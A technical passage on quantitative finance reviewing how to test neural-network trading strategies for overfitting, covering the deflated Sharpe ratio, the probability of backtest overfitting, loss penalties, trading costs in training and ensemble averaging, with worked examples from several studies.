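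## Choosing and testing the best of many trained strategies

Researchers usually train several models, varying the architecture, loss, random seed, list of assets and start date, and keep the one with the best Sharpe ratio. Fernandes and Desell (2026), in *Financially Guided Deep Portfolio Optimization*, started with 16 combinations of financial criteria as training losses and kept two. They paired these with seven network architectures and ran 100 tuning trials for each of the 14 pairs, a total of 1,400 trials on the same two years of validation data. They then evaluated six finalists on the test data.

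Choosing among trained models exploits chance just as fitting parameters does, but the formulas in the previous section count only the parameters. In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) therefore ask how many features, architectures, assets, periods and settings researchers tried before reporting each profit. If a paper doesn't give the number, they treat it as unknown rather than assume it is favourable.

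### How good the best worthless strategy looks

A strategy's t-statistic is its annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so among candidates that cover the same years, the one with the highest Sharpe ratio also has the highest t-statistic. The usual t-statistic cut-off of 2 applies to a single strategy chosen in advance. A worthless strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, exceeds it about 2.3 per cent of the time. Among 100 independent worthless strategies, the chance that at least one exceeds it is $1 - 0.977^{100}$, or about 90 per cent. *Backtesting* similarly notes that if a researcher tries 100 variables to explain some data, a few will reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck.

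The expected t-statistic of the best of $N$ independent worthless strategies is approximately

$$m_N = 0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1N\Big) + 0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and $e$ is 2.718. Dividing by the square root of the number of years gives the expected best Sharpe ratio:

| Strategies tried | t-statistic of the best | Best ratio, 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
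|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.79 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 2.30 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 2.73 | 1.22 | 0.70 |

A blog post, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), checks the formula by simulation. For 100 strategies and one year of data, the formula gives a best Sharpe ratio of 2.53 and the simulation gives 2.50.

The table also shows that fitting ten parameters to ten years of noise produces an in-sample Sharpe ratio of about 1, as much as picking the best of 1,000 independent strategies.

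Solving the formula for the number of years gives the minimum backtest length, which *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes as one remedy for excessive searching. The best of $N$ worthless strategies has an expected ratio of 1 when the backtest covers $m_N^2$ years, which is 2.5 years for 10 strategies, 6.4 for 100 and 10.6 for 1,000. With less data, a ratio of 1 is no higher than the best ratio expected from luck alone.

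In practice, candidate strategies are seldom independent. Two copies of a network that differ only in their random seed may hold nearly the same positions. If the returns of every pair of strategies have a correlation of $\rho$, the best one's expected lead over the average is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 strategies has an expected lead of only 0.8 standard errors, about the same as the best of three independent strategies.

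### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a winning strategy's Sharpe ratio for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The first step is to calculate a hurdle, the ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\; m_N .$$

$V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The second step measures how far the winner's ratio lies above the hurdle, in standard errors, and converts the distance to a probability:

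$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\,SR+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of returns, $\gamma_3$ is their skewness, and $\gamma_4$ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. All ratios are per period.

The blog post's example is a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, the best of 100 trials. The trials' annual ratios have a variance of 0.5, so the hurdle is $0.707 \times 2.53 = 1.79$. On a daily scale, the strategy's ratio is 0.157 and the hurdle is 0.113. The gap of 0.045 times $\sqrt{1249}$ is 1.58. The returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, which makes the denominator 1.24. The deflated ratio is therefore $\Phi(1.28) = 0.90$, below the usual threshold of 0.95. Without the hurdle, the same strategy would have a t-statistic of 4.5. The deflated ratio would be 0.99 with 10 trials and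 0.64 with 1,000.

The 0.90 is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals the hurdle would show a ratio below 2.5. The post makes the common mistake of reading it as a 90 per cent chance that this strategy's true ratio is positive. That chance also depends on how many good strategies there were to find.

A second problem is that the formula treats all of the variance $V$ in the strategies' Sharpe ratios as luck. Over 1,250 days, luck alone gives independent worthless strategies a variance of about 0.2, so the example's 0.5 suggests that some of the 100 strategies really were better than others. With a variance of 0.2, the deflated ratio would be 0.99.

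The deflated ratio is also stricter than an ordinary 5 per cent test. If the trials differ only by luck, the best of 100 needs a t-statistic of about 4.2 to reach a deflated ratio of 0.95. The ordinary test requires only 3.3, which the best of 100 worthless strategies exceeds 5 per cent of the time. The network of Wood and colleagues, with a t-statistic of 3.69, would pass the deflated test if it were the best of fewer than 30 independent attempts on the test years, and the ordinary test if it were the best of up to about 450.

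### Counting the trials

Both tests need $N$, but few papers report it. Even a careful researcher may not know whether to count random seeds, ideas dropped after a glance at a chart, or other people's failed attempts on the same data.

Some recent studies record their trials from the start. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a single program evaluates and automatically logs every strategy that an AI agent composes. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials by the time it tested its planned strategies. With that many trials and only 139 test days, the hurdle was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or more than 4 a year, far above that of any strategy in the study. Most of the logged results were measures other than Sharpe ratios, such as training losses, so the paper calculated the hurdle from the theoretical variance of a Sharpe ratio instead of the variance across trials.

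When the record of trials is incomplete, researchers have to use cruder methods. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which tests trading signals from language models, takes the variance from seven versions of a selling rule, the only trials that could still be rerun. The earlier trials had also varied the buying rule. *QuantCortex* (2026) reports ordinary intervals when the history is incomplete and states that they are conditional on the strategies in the study.

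Counting near-copies of a strategy as separate trials creates the opposite error, setting the hurdle too high. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates an effective number of independent trials from the correlations between the settings tried. This helps only to the extent that similar settings lead to similar trades. White's Reality Check doesn't need a count of trials. It resamples dates, using the same dates for every candidate's returns, and records how good the best candidate looks by luck. This keeps the correlations between strategies but requires the returns of every candidate, including the discarded ones.

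Sometimes the result is clear despite these difficulties. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.42. A deflated ratio below 0.5 means that the best version's Sharpe ratio was below the hurdle.

### Estimating the winner's true ratio

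A test can reject luck without telling the investor what to expect. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared ways of estimating the true ratio of the strategy with the highest observed one. One obvious method subtracts the expected luck of the winner. A James–Stein estimate instead pulls the winner towards the average of all the candidates:

$$\bar S + s\,(S_{\text{best}} - \bar S), \qquad s = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{(N-2)/T}{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\right),$$

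where $S_i$ are the observed annual ratios, $\bar S$ is their average and $T$ is the number of years.

Suppose 100 strategies have four years of data, an average observed Sharpe ratio of zero and a variance across strategies of 0.5. Luck contributes $1/T = 0.25$, or half of that variance, and real differences contribute the other half. Then $s = 1 - 24.5/50 = 0.51$, so a winner with an observed ratio of 1.8 has an estimated true ratio of $0.51 \times 1.8 = 0.92$. Subtracting the expected luck of $0.5 \times 2.53$ instead gives 0.53, which is too low because the winner probably owes its place partly to skill.

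In 60,000 simulations with independent returns, Pav measured how well each method ranked winners from different searches by their true Sharpe ratios, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The James–Stein estimate scored 0.57, subtracting expected luck scored 0.45, and the raw Sharpe ratio scored 0.15. Ranking research teams by the raw ratio of their best strategy is therefore little better than chance when some teams have searched more than others. When the strategies' returns had correlations above 0.75, the raw ratio scored 0.32 and James–Stein only 0.22, because picking the best strategy inflates its ratio less when the strategies share the same luck.

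### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach is to test whether the strategy that performs best in one part of the data also performs well in the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, start from a table of returns with a row for each date and a column for each strategy tried. They cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks of equal length and use eight as in-sample data and the other eight as out-of-sample data. There are 12,870 ways to pick the eight in-sample blocks.

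For each split, the method finds the version with the best in-sample Sharpe ratio and its out-of-sample rank among all the versions. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which this version ranks below the median. The number of trials is not an input, but the table must contain every trial.

Bailey and colleagues simulated 1,000 daily prices with no pattern, then searched 8,800 versions of a rule that holds the asset for a few days each month. The versions differed in the entry day, the holding period, the loss that triggers a sale and the direction of the trade. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which was significant at the 1 per cent level in an ordinary test. The probability of overfitting was 55 per cent, and in 53 per cent of the splits of the data, the in-sample winner had a negative Sharpe ratio out of sample.

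They repeated the search after adding a real monthly effect to the prices, which raised the average return on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13 per cent.

If the strategies differ only by luck, the probability should be about 50 per cent, because the in-sample winner is equally likely to land in either half of the later ranking. In another of their tests, with 100 random strategies, the probability was close to 100 per cent because they had adjusted each strategy to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period, so whatever it gained in one half of the data it had to lose in the other. When one strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the other 99 had a ratio of zero, the probability fell to between 10 and 20 per cent for 1,000 days of data,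 and to at most 4 per cent for 2,000 days.

The measure only compares versions, so it doesn't show whether any of them makes money. If all the versions are equally good, the probability is about one half, even though any of them would be worth holding. If they are all bad, the least bad may win consistently and give a low probability. Bailey and colleagues point out the first case. They also warn that the method can't detect unrealistic trading costs, and that using it to guide the search would make it worthless as a check.

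The table should contain walk-forward returns, especially for neural networks, so that the method tests only the choice between versions. If it contains returns from the years used to train each network, a network that has memorised those years will rank near the top in every block, and the estimated probability of overfitting will be misleadingly low.

The large number of splits also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues calculate a standard error below half a percentage point from the 12,870 splits, as if these were independent. But all the splits reuse the same four years of daily data, and *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises Bailey and colleagues for not examining more deeply the effect of such strongly correlated test sets.

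### One split or many

Bailey and colleagues developed their method because they distrust the hold-out test, in which a researcher keeps back one period for testing. The researcher may already have used that period, or may remember how markets behaved in it. A short test period gives noisy results, and a long one takes the most recent data away from training. They add that a hold-out test doesn't account for the number of strategies tried. This last objection applies only if the researcher tests more than one strategy on the held-out data. If the researcher tests a single strategy there once, the result needs no correction for the strategies discarded earlier.

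The noise is a serious problem for neural portfolio strategies. In one comparison with classical methods, neural strategies often scored well on a single train-test split, but the researchers found these scores misleading. They then applied the block method above across many test periods and varied the assets in the portfolio. Some neural strategies still beat equal weights systematically when set up correctly. But none of the almost 30 models consistently beat a minimum-variance portfolio without short selling, on either the Sharpe ratio or an investor's utility. That portfolio uses no return forecasts, so beating equal weights is weak evidence that a network has learned to predict returns.

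### What two years can establish

Fernandes and Desell test their networks from January 2022 to November 2023, a period of 480 trading days. Each network divides its capital among 50 large US stocks and keeps those weights for 60 days, so a full run includes only eight portfolio decisions. The best of the six finalists had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.29 after costs, compared with −0.02 for the S&P 500 and −0.20 for an equal-weighted portfolio of the same stocks.

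Fernandes and Desell report a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.36 and a t-statistic of 8.95 for the improvement over the S&P 500. They calculated both from 30 copies of the network with different random seeds, all trading on the same 480 days. The interval therefore measures how much the result depends on the seed, but not how much it depends on the market. Using 300 seeds on the same 480 days would raise the t-statistic to about 28.

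For 1.9 years of returns, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.72. An estimated ratio of 0.29 therefore has a t-statistic of 0.4 and a confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.7, which includes both very bad and very good strategies. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.29 needs about 48 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2.

Comparing two portfolios is more precise because they share many of the same market movements. If the network's returns have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the S&P 500, the difference between their Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.32, so the observed difference of 0.31 is about one standard error. The network's lead over equal weights is 0.49, or 1.5 standard errors under the same assumption.

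Choosing the best of the six finalists biases these numbers, but the 1,400 tuning trials don't, because they used only earlier data. The finalists averaged a ratio of 0.05, and the winner was 0.24 above that. If their returns also had correlations of 0.9, luck alone would put the best of six about 0.29 above the average. Fernandes and Desell call the study a proof of concept and name the single test period as a limitation. Their results show that the training method works reliably across seeds, but can't show that it beats the market.

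### Confidence intervals for estimated forecasts

With 35 years of test data, Barendse and Cheng can establish much more. They aim to estimate the Sharpe ratio that a position rule would have if it used the true expected returns. Adding stocks doesn't remove a model's errors about information that all the stocks share, so the usual confidence interval can be narrow and still centre on the wrong value.

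Their correction is easiest to follow for one asset. Let $\mu$ be the true expected return in a given month and $m$ the forecast, and let the position equal the forecast. With perfect forecasts the expected profit would be $\mu^2$. With the actual forecast it is $m\mu$, so an error of $e = m - \mu$ changes the profit by $\mu e$. Barendse and Cheng subtract a term that combines the forecast, the slope of the position rule and the forecast's miss, $m - r$. The slope is 1 in this case, so the corrected profit is

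$$m r - m(m - r) = 2mr - m^2,$$

which has an expected value of

$$2m\mu - m^2 = \mu^2 - e^2 .$$

The forecast error now enters only as a square. If the true expected return is 1 per cent and the forecast is 1.2 per cent, the target is 1, the uncorrected value is 1.2 and the corrected value is 0.96. A similar term corrects the average squared profit, which also requires an estimate of the covariance matrix. The two corrected averages give the Sharpe ratio and its standard error. The forecasts and the covariance matrix come from data before the test month.

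Barendse and Cheng replace the decile rule with a smooth version because the correction requires the slope of the position rule. In the market-timing simulations from the previous section, the usual 5 per cent test rejected the true Sharpe ratio far too often, while the corrected test rejected it between 4.5 and 7.4 per cent of the time. Their proof for neural networks is more limited because it requires the true relation to have more bounded derivatives than there are inputs, which is a strong assumption when the model uses 94 company characteristics.

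They applied the method to US stocks from 1987 to 2021, with nine forecasting models trained on squared error. The table shows five of them. The timing columns show tests of whether the ratio is above zero, and the last two columns show tests of whether the long-short portfolio has a higher ratio than the S&P 500's 0.61.

| Forecasting model | Timing ratio | t, usual | t, corrected | Long-short ratio | t of gain, usual | t of gain, corrected |
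|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on three inputs | 0.46 | 2.55 | 3.59 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 0.53 | 2.77 | 2.92 | 1.69 | 3.59 | 3.86 |
| Neural network, 1 hidden layer | 0.61 | 2.78 | 3.24 | 2.20 | 5.52 | 5.72 |
| Neural network, 2 hidden layers | 0.49 | 2.50 | 1.78 | 1.47 | 2.49 | 3.68 |
| Neural network, 4 hidden layers | 0.51 | 2.57 | 1.75 | 0.11 | −2.01 | −0.28 |

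The usual test found all nine ratios from timing the S&P 500 significantly above zero, but only six remained so after the correction. For the network with two hidden layers, the ratio barely changed but its standard error rose from 0.20 to 0.27. For the simple regression, however, the correction strengthened the evidence by raising the t-statistic. The comparison with passive benchmarks is more important, because an investor could have had a positive ratio by just holding the index. No timing strategy significantly beat any of the three benchmarks, with or without the correction.

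The strongest long-short results held up in testing. Five of the nine portfolios significantly beat all three benchmarks on both tests, and four of these did so at every degree of smoothing that Barendse and Cheng tried. Their correction doesn't adjust for picking the best of nine models, but a t-statistic of 5.7 is far above the 3.3 expected from the best of 1,000 worthless strategies. Even so, researchers may have originally chosen some of the 94 characteristics because they had predicted returns in the same decades, and a high t-statistic can't rule that out.

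## Penalties, mixed losses and trading costs

A flexible network trained only on the Sharpe ratio fits a lot of noise, and the tests in the previous section detect this only after training. Researchers therefore also change the training objective by adding penalties for bad periods or unwanted risks, subtracting trading costs from the returns, or mixing in a forecasting loss. DeePM, the network that Wood and colleagues built to trade 50 futures and currency contracts, combines a penalty with trading costs, and its tests from 2010 to 2025 show the effect of each.

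### A penalty on the worst quarters

A good Sharpe ratio over many years can hide long stretches of losses. To make the network perform in bad periods too, Wood and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -SR_{\text{pool}} - \lambda\,\text{SoftMin}_\tau(SR_1,\dots,SR_B).$$

$SR_{\text{pool}}$ is the single Sharpe ratio of the whole batch. $SR_b$ is the annualised ratio of a single sequence of 63 trading days, or one quarter. The soft minimum is a smooth version of the lowest of these quarterly ratios:

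$$\text{SoftMin}_\tau = -\tau \log\Big(\frac1B\sum_b e^{-SR_b/\tau}\Big).$$

The soft minimum is close to the lowest ratio when $\tau$ is small and close to the average when $\tau$ is large. Suppose four quarters have ratios of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The soft minimum is then −0.05 for $\tau = 1$, −0.72 for $\tau = 0.2$ and −0.93 for $\tau = 0.05$.

The table compares this strategy with a steadier one, using $\tau = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

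| | Quarterly ratios | Pooled ratio | Soft minimum | Pooled + 0.1 × soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.50 | −0.72 | 0.43 |
| Steady | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

On the pooled ratio alone, training would prefer the uneven strategy. With the penalty, it prefers the steady one.

Each quarter's effect on the soft minimum is proportional to $e^{-SR_b/\tau}$. In the uneven strategy, the worst quarter has 99.3 per cent of the weight. Wood and colleagues describe this as training against an adversary who chooses the weights to make the average ratio as low as possible, but is penalised for departing from equal weights. Here the weighted average is −0.99 and the penalty adds 0.27, which gives the soft minimum of −0.72.

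The low Sharpe ratios that the adversary finds are mostly due to chance. A ratio measured over one quarter has a standard error of about 2, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 in every quarter would show a ratio of about −3.7 in the worst of 64 quarters. If that quarter gets all the weight, each of its days affects training about seven times as much as a day in any other quarter (ignoring the volatility terms in the gradient).

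The paper gives inconsistent settings for the penalty. The training description and hyperparameter list have $\tau = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, but the results section has $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ for the same model. The steady strategy in the table wins with either pair, but raising $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the second-worst quarter's weight from 0.7 to 12 per cent, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which pair is right.

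### Penalties that a smaller portfolio can avoid

DeePM can't reduce its penalty by holding less of everything, because the soft minimum is computed from Sharpe ratios. Many other penalties can be reduced this way. In *Taming the Greeks*, Tan, Roberts and Zohren (2026) trained a network to trade straddles on the shares in the Nasdaq 100 index. A straddle combines an option that gains when a share rises with one that gains when it falls, so it pays off after a large move in either direction. It starts with almost no exposure to the direction of the share price, but develops one as the price moves.

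If a penalty on the portfolio's total directional exposure is added to the Sharpe ratio objective, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking every position towards zero instead of hedging. Halving every position halves the exposure and leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, so the portfolio can appear well hedged only because its positions are tiny.

Tan and colleagues therefore divide the exposure by the total size of the positions. Suppose a portfolio holds 0.6 of a straddle with an exposure of 0.3 per unit and −0.4 of one with an exposure of 0.1. The total exposure is 0.14 and the total size is 1, so the penalty is based on a ratio of 0.14. Halving both positions reduces the exposure to 0.07 and the total size to 0.5, which leaves the ratio at 0.14. With a well-chosen strength, the corrected penalty reduced directional exposure on new data and improved risk-adjusted returns. Fixing the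 overall size of the outputs, as Chapados and Bengio did with their penalty on output length, would also prevent the shrinking.

### The low-trading solution

For the main DeePM results, Wood and colleagues scaled every strategy to a volatility of 10 per cent a year and charged full trading costs in the test, regardless of the costs applied in training.

| Version | Sharpe ratio before costs | After costs | Average holding period (days) | Maximum drawdown | Correlation with passive portfolio |
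|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.29 | 0.93 | 7.1 | 16.0% | 0.52 |
| Pooled Sharpe loss alone | 0.79 | 0.68 | 18.4 | 13.0% | 0.62 |
| No trading costs in training | 1.17 | 0.56 | 4.9 | 32.1% | 0.33 |
| Full trading costs in training | 0.81 | 0.70 | 19.0 | 16.4% | 0.70 |
| Best single network | 1.11 | 0.72 | 6.6 | 16.8% | 0.38 |
| Passive, equal risk in each asset | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 27.1% | 1.00 |

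Without the penalty, the Sharpe ratio after costs falls from 0.93 to 0.68. The network also holds its positions more than twice as long, and its returns move more closely with those of the passive portfolio. Wood and colleagues call this the "inertia trap". In their explanation, training can lower volatility and trading costs more easily than it can raise returns, so it produces a portfolio that trades slowly and mostly earns what the markets earn.

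Shrinking every position wouldn't help, so the network has to find a steadier mix, and a diversified portfolio that rarely changes is easy to find. Two other changes to DeePM had similar results. Charging the full trading costs in training gave a ratio of 0.70 and a holding period of 19.0 days. Removing a gate that lets the network phase in information from other assets gave 0.71 and 14.5 days. In both cases the correlation with the passive portfolio was 0.70.

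This can happen even without trading costs. Pollok and Robik (2026), in *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing*, trained two kinds of network on the Sharpe ratio before costs and tested them on 16 futures from 2011 to 2024. Their transformer, a network that compares all the days in its input with one another, replaced only about 2 per cent of its portfolio a day. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.55, against 0.52 for equal weights, and in a resampling test the probability that it was the better strategy was only 59 per cent. They point out that when markets drift upwards, a network can raise its Sharpe ratio by learning a steady exposure to them, without any skill at timing.

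DeePM's penalty discourages mostly long portfolios because they have very bad quarters when many markets fall together. The benefit came from higher returns, but the penalised network had a larger maximum drawdown than the unpenalised one, 16.0 against 13.0 per cent.

The evidence for the penalty is suggestive but not conclusive. With 16 years of data, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25. If the two versions' returns have a correlation of 0.8, the 0.25 difference between their Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.16. DeePM's lead over the passive portfolio has a t-statistic of 1.85, just below the usual cut-off of 2.

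Wood and colleagues also removed parts from their best-performing version. If they chose that version by its results in the test years, its ratio of 0.93 is partly luck, which makes every removal look harmful. The ranking also changed over time. A version with different price inputs had a lower ratio over the whole period (0.84) but a higher one from 2020 to 2025 (0.97 against 0.79).

They call the choice of loss the most important part of the design, but leaving trading costs out of training did more harm than removing their chosen loss. Removing the fixed map of economic links between assets, such as the link between oil and the Canadian dollar, did less harm than either and lowered the ratio to 0.79.

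### Charging for trades during training

DeePM's return after costs is

$$p_{t+1} = \frac1N\sum_i b_{i,t}\,\frac{r_{i,t+1}}{\hat\sigma_{i,t}} \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i c_i\,\lvert w_{i,t}-w_{i,t-1}\rvert, \qquad w_{i,t} = \frac{b_{i,t}}{\hat\sigma_{i,t}}.$$

As before, $b$ is the network's output between −1 and 1 and $\hat\sigma$ is the asset's daily volatility. The cost $c_i$ is a fraction of the amount traded, and $\gamma$ is the share of that cost charged in training. Wood and colleagues set $c_i$ by taking the smallest price step the exchange allows and adjusting it for how easily a large investor can trade. This gives costs of 0.0025 per cent for S&P 500 futures, 0.025 per cent for corn and 0.15 per cent for orange juice.

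Because the position is divided by volatility, the cost of taking a given amount of risk is $c_i/\hat\sigma_i$. Corn costs 0.025 per cent to trade and has a daily volatility of 1.5 per cent, so its cost is 1.7 per cent of a typical daily move. A two-year Treasury note costs a tenth as much to trade, 0.0025 per cent, but its daily volatility is only 0.1 per cent, so it costs more per unit of risk, at 2.5 per cent of a typical daily move.

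A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 earns about 3 per cent of a day's volatility per day. Buying and selling corn costs 3.3 per cent of a day's volatility, so a position held for one day would earn nothing on average. A position held for five days would keep about four-fifths of its profit.

The cost depends on the change in $w$, so it can arise even when the network's output stays the same. For example, a rise in volatility shrinks $w$ and forces a sale.

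For a portfolio whose weights add up to one, price changes alone also move the weights. Suppose an investor holds two stocks in equal amounts and one rises by 10 per cent. The weights drift to 52.4 and 47.6 per cent. Leaving the portfolio alone costs nothing, but restoring equal weights means selling 2.4 per cent of it. A formula that compares today's target weights with yesterday's assigns a trading cost to the investor who does nothing and none to the one who rebalances. Schneider and Kuhn therefore measure trades from the drifted weights.

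Charging for trades in this way produces a no-trade zone, a range around the ideal portfolio in which it is best not to trade. The loss from being off the ideal grows with the square of the distance, whereas the trading cost grows in proportion to it. If holding $d$ units too many costs $d^2$ and each unit traded costs 0.1, trading is worthwhile only until $d$ has fallen to 0.05.

DeePM's performance depended heavily on how much of the trading cost was charged in training. Its Sharpe ratio after full costs was 0.56 with no charge in training, 0.93 with half the cost and 0.70 with all of it. With no charge, the network traded on patterns too small to cover the cost of exploiting them. Its ratio before costs was also lower than with half the cost, 1.17 against 1.29, so some of those patterns were probably noise. A moderate charge therefore also protects against overfitting.

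The Momentum Transformer, an earlier network that Wood and colleagues trained for comparison, gained much less. Its ratio rose from 0.60 without the charge to 0.66 with half of it. They attribute the smaller gain to the network processing each asset separately. A network that processes all the assets together, they argue, can find many more false opportunities, such as buying one contract and shorting another because of a passing difference between them.

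Pollok and Robik had less success with costs in the loss. Their LSTM, a network that reads past returns in order and keeps a running memory, replaced 17 per cent of its portfolio a day, so a trading cost of 0.02 per cent reduced its Sharpe ratio from 0.50 to 0.33. A turnover penalty in the loss reduced the LSTM's trading but didn't improve its results enough to overtake the transformer. The penalty was too restrictive for the transformer, which already traded little.

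### Averaging many networks

Two copies of a network with different random starting points learn somewhat different rules. If one copy buys 0.2 of an asset while the other sells 0.1, an investor who holds the average of their positions buys only 0.05. Trading each copy separately with half the money would mean trading 0.15. In general,

$$\Big\lvert \frac1K\sum_k \Delta w^{(k)} \Big\rvert \;\le\; \frac1K\sum_k \big\lvert \Delta w^{(k)} \big\rvert ,$$

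so the averaged portfolio never costs more to trade than the copies do on average.

Wood and colleagues use this to explain why charging half the cost worked best. Training charges each copy for all its own trades, but some of those trades will cancel out when the copies are averaged, so charging the full cost overstates what the investor will pay. Under assumptions about how profit and turnover respond to the charge, they prove that the best charge falls as the number of copies grows, but not that it should be half the cost.

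Their results suggest that lower costs are a small part of the benefit of averaging. Costs reduced the Sharpe ratio of the best single network by 0.39 and that of the average of 25 networks by 0.36. Averaging also cancels some of the positions, so trading relative to portfolio size fell only slightly. Another possible reason the full charge did worse is that it pushed training into the low-trading solution. Training single networks with different charges would help separate the two explanations.

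Most of the gain came before costs. If each of $K$ networks has a Sharpe ratio of $S$ and their returns have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the average has a ratio of

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}}.$$

A correlation of 0.7 would explain the rise from 1.11 for the best single network to 1.30 for the best ten. At that correlation, the formula predicts almost no further gain from adding more networks, and Wood and colleagues found none. After costs, the ratio was 0.72 for one network and 0.93 for both ten and 25. Using all 50 lowered it to 0.86 because the other 25 had the worst validation results.

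With the same correlation, three copies give 60 per cent of the possible improvement. Pollok and Robik found that averaging three copies of their transformer removed much of the variation between random starts and that adding more made no material difference. No other refinement reliably helped, including larger sets of inputs, separate settings for each type of asset and combinations of the two kinds of network.

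### What DeePM was compared with

Wood and colleagues report that DeePM's ratio is about twice that of two-stage methods, the best of which had a ratio of 0.47 after costs. These methods start from a trend signal, such as the sign of the asset's return over the past year, and use a separate rule to set the positions.

One of these methods, a mean-variance optimiser, had a ratio of −0.07 after costs, mainly because it traded too much. Before costs its ratio was 0.55, slightly higher than the 0.51 from simply following the trend signal. Adding a penalty that pulls each day's positions towards those of the day before raised the ratio after costs to 0.47. Wood and colleagues instead blame the poor result on errors in the estimated covariances, which the optimiser magnifies.

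None of these baselines fits a forecast by squared error. DeePM's lead over them combines the effects of the neural network, its inputs, the averaging and the training objective. To isolate the objective's effect, a researcher would have to train the same network on squared error, divide its forecasts by the variance, control turnover equally well and average the same number of copies.

The comparison with the Momentum Transformer doesn't settle the matter either, because that model was also a network trained on trading results. It had no penalty on bad quarters, and its ratio of 0.66 was almost the same as DeePM's 0.68 without the penalty. Most of the gap between the Momentum Transformer and the full DeePM may therefore come from the penalty rather than DeePM's more elaborate design.

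### Adding a forecasting loss

Instead of choosing between squared error and the Sharpe ratio, a researcher can train on both. Michael, Cucuringu and Howison (2024), in *A GCN-LSTM Approach for ES-Mini and VX Futures Forecasting*, forecast the hourly returns of futures on the S&P 500 and on the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{SR},$$

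where $\mathcal{L}_{SR}$ is the negative Sharpe ratio from trading on the sign of the forecast. To get a gradient, they replace the sign of a forecast $f$ with $\tanh(f/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a very small number. They then trained the same network on each loss separately. These are the Sharpe ratios for the contracts closest to expiry:

| Training loss | S&P 500 futures | VIX futures |
|---|---|---|
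| Squared error and Sharpe ratio | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Squared error alone | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Sharpe ratio alone | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| Absolute error alone | −0.14 | −0.32 |

The mixed loss did far better than either of its parts. The Sharpe ratio alone may have failed because of the smoothing. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 per cent, a forecast of 0.1 per cent gives $\tanh(10)$, where the gradient is practically zero. Squared error still has a gradient there and pulls the forecasts back towards a realistic size. If so, the squared-error term repairs a badly scaled Sharpe loss, and a smoother position rule might have done the same.

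The figures are not very reliable. For the VIX contract, the table of main results gives the mixed loss a ratio of 2.49, not 1.33. The first training window uses at least three of the ten years of data, which leaves at most seven for testing, so each ratio has a standard error of about 0.4 or more. Michael and colleagues also leave out trading costs, although their strategy can reverse its position every hour.

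### Forecasting as an extra lesson

*Foresee to Trade* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecasting loss to help train a network that chooses trades. The network condenses market data and the investor's current holdings into 64 numbers. One branch uses these numbers to choose trades, and another uses them to forecast how each stock will perform over the next five days relative to the average stock. Training both branches affects how the network computes the 64 numbers, so the forecasting loss influences the trades even though the forecasting branch is removed after training.

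The trading branch is trained on profit after costs rather than the Sharpe ratio. Five simulated accounts start with the same holdings and trade through the same stretch of history, each with different random variations in its trades. An account's score is its profit minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes the trades of high-scoring accounts more likely. Using the same stretch for all five reduces the effect of market luck on the scores. In a test without the forecasting branch, the total return on the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index was 56 per cent when the accounts shared a stretch and 46 per cent when each had its own.

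Profit is still a sparse lesson, because each account gets one score for 1,024 days of trading. The forecasting branch gets a separate target for every stock on every day. For each target $y$, it predicts a value $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$, and its loss is

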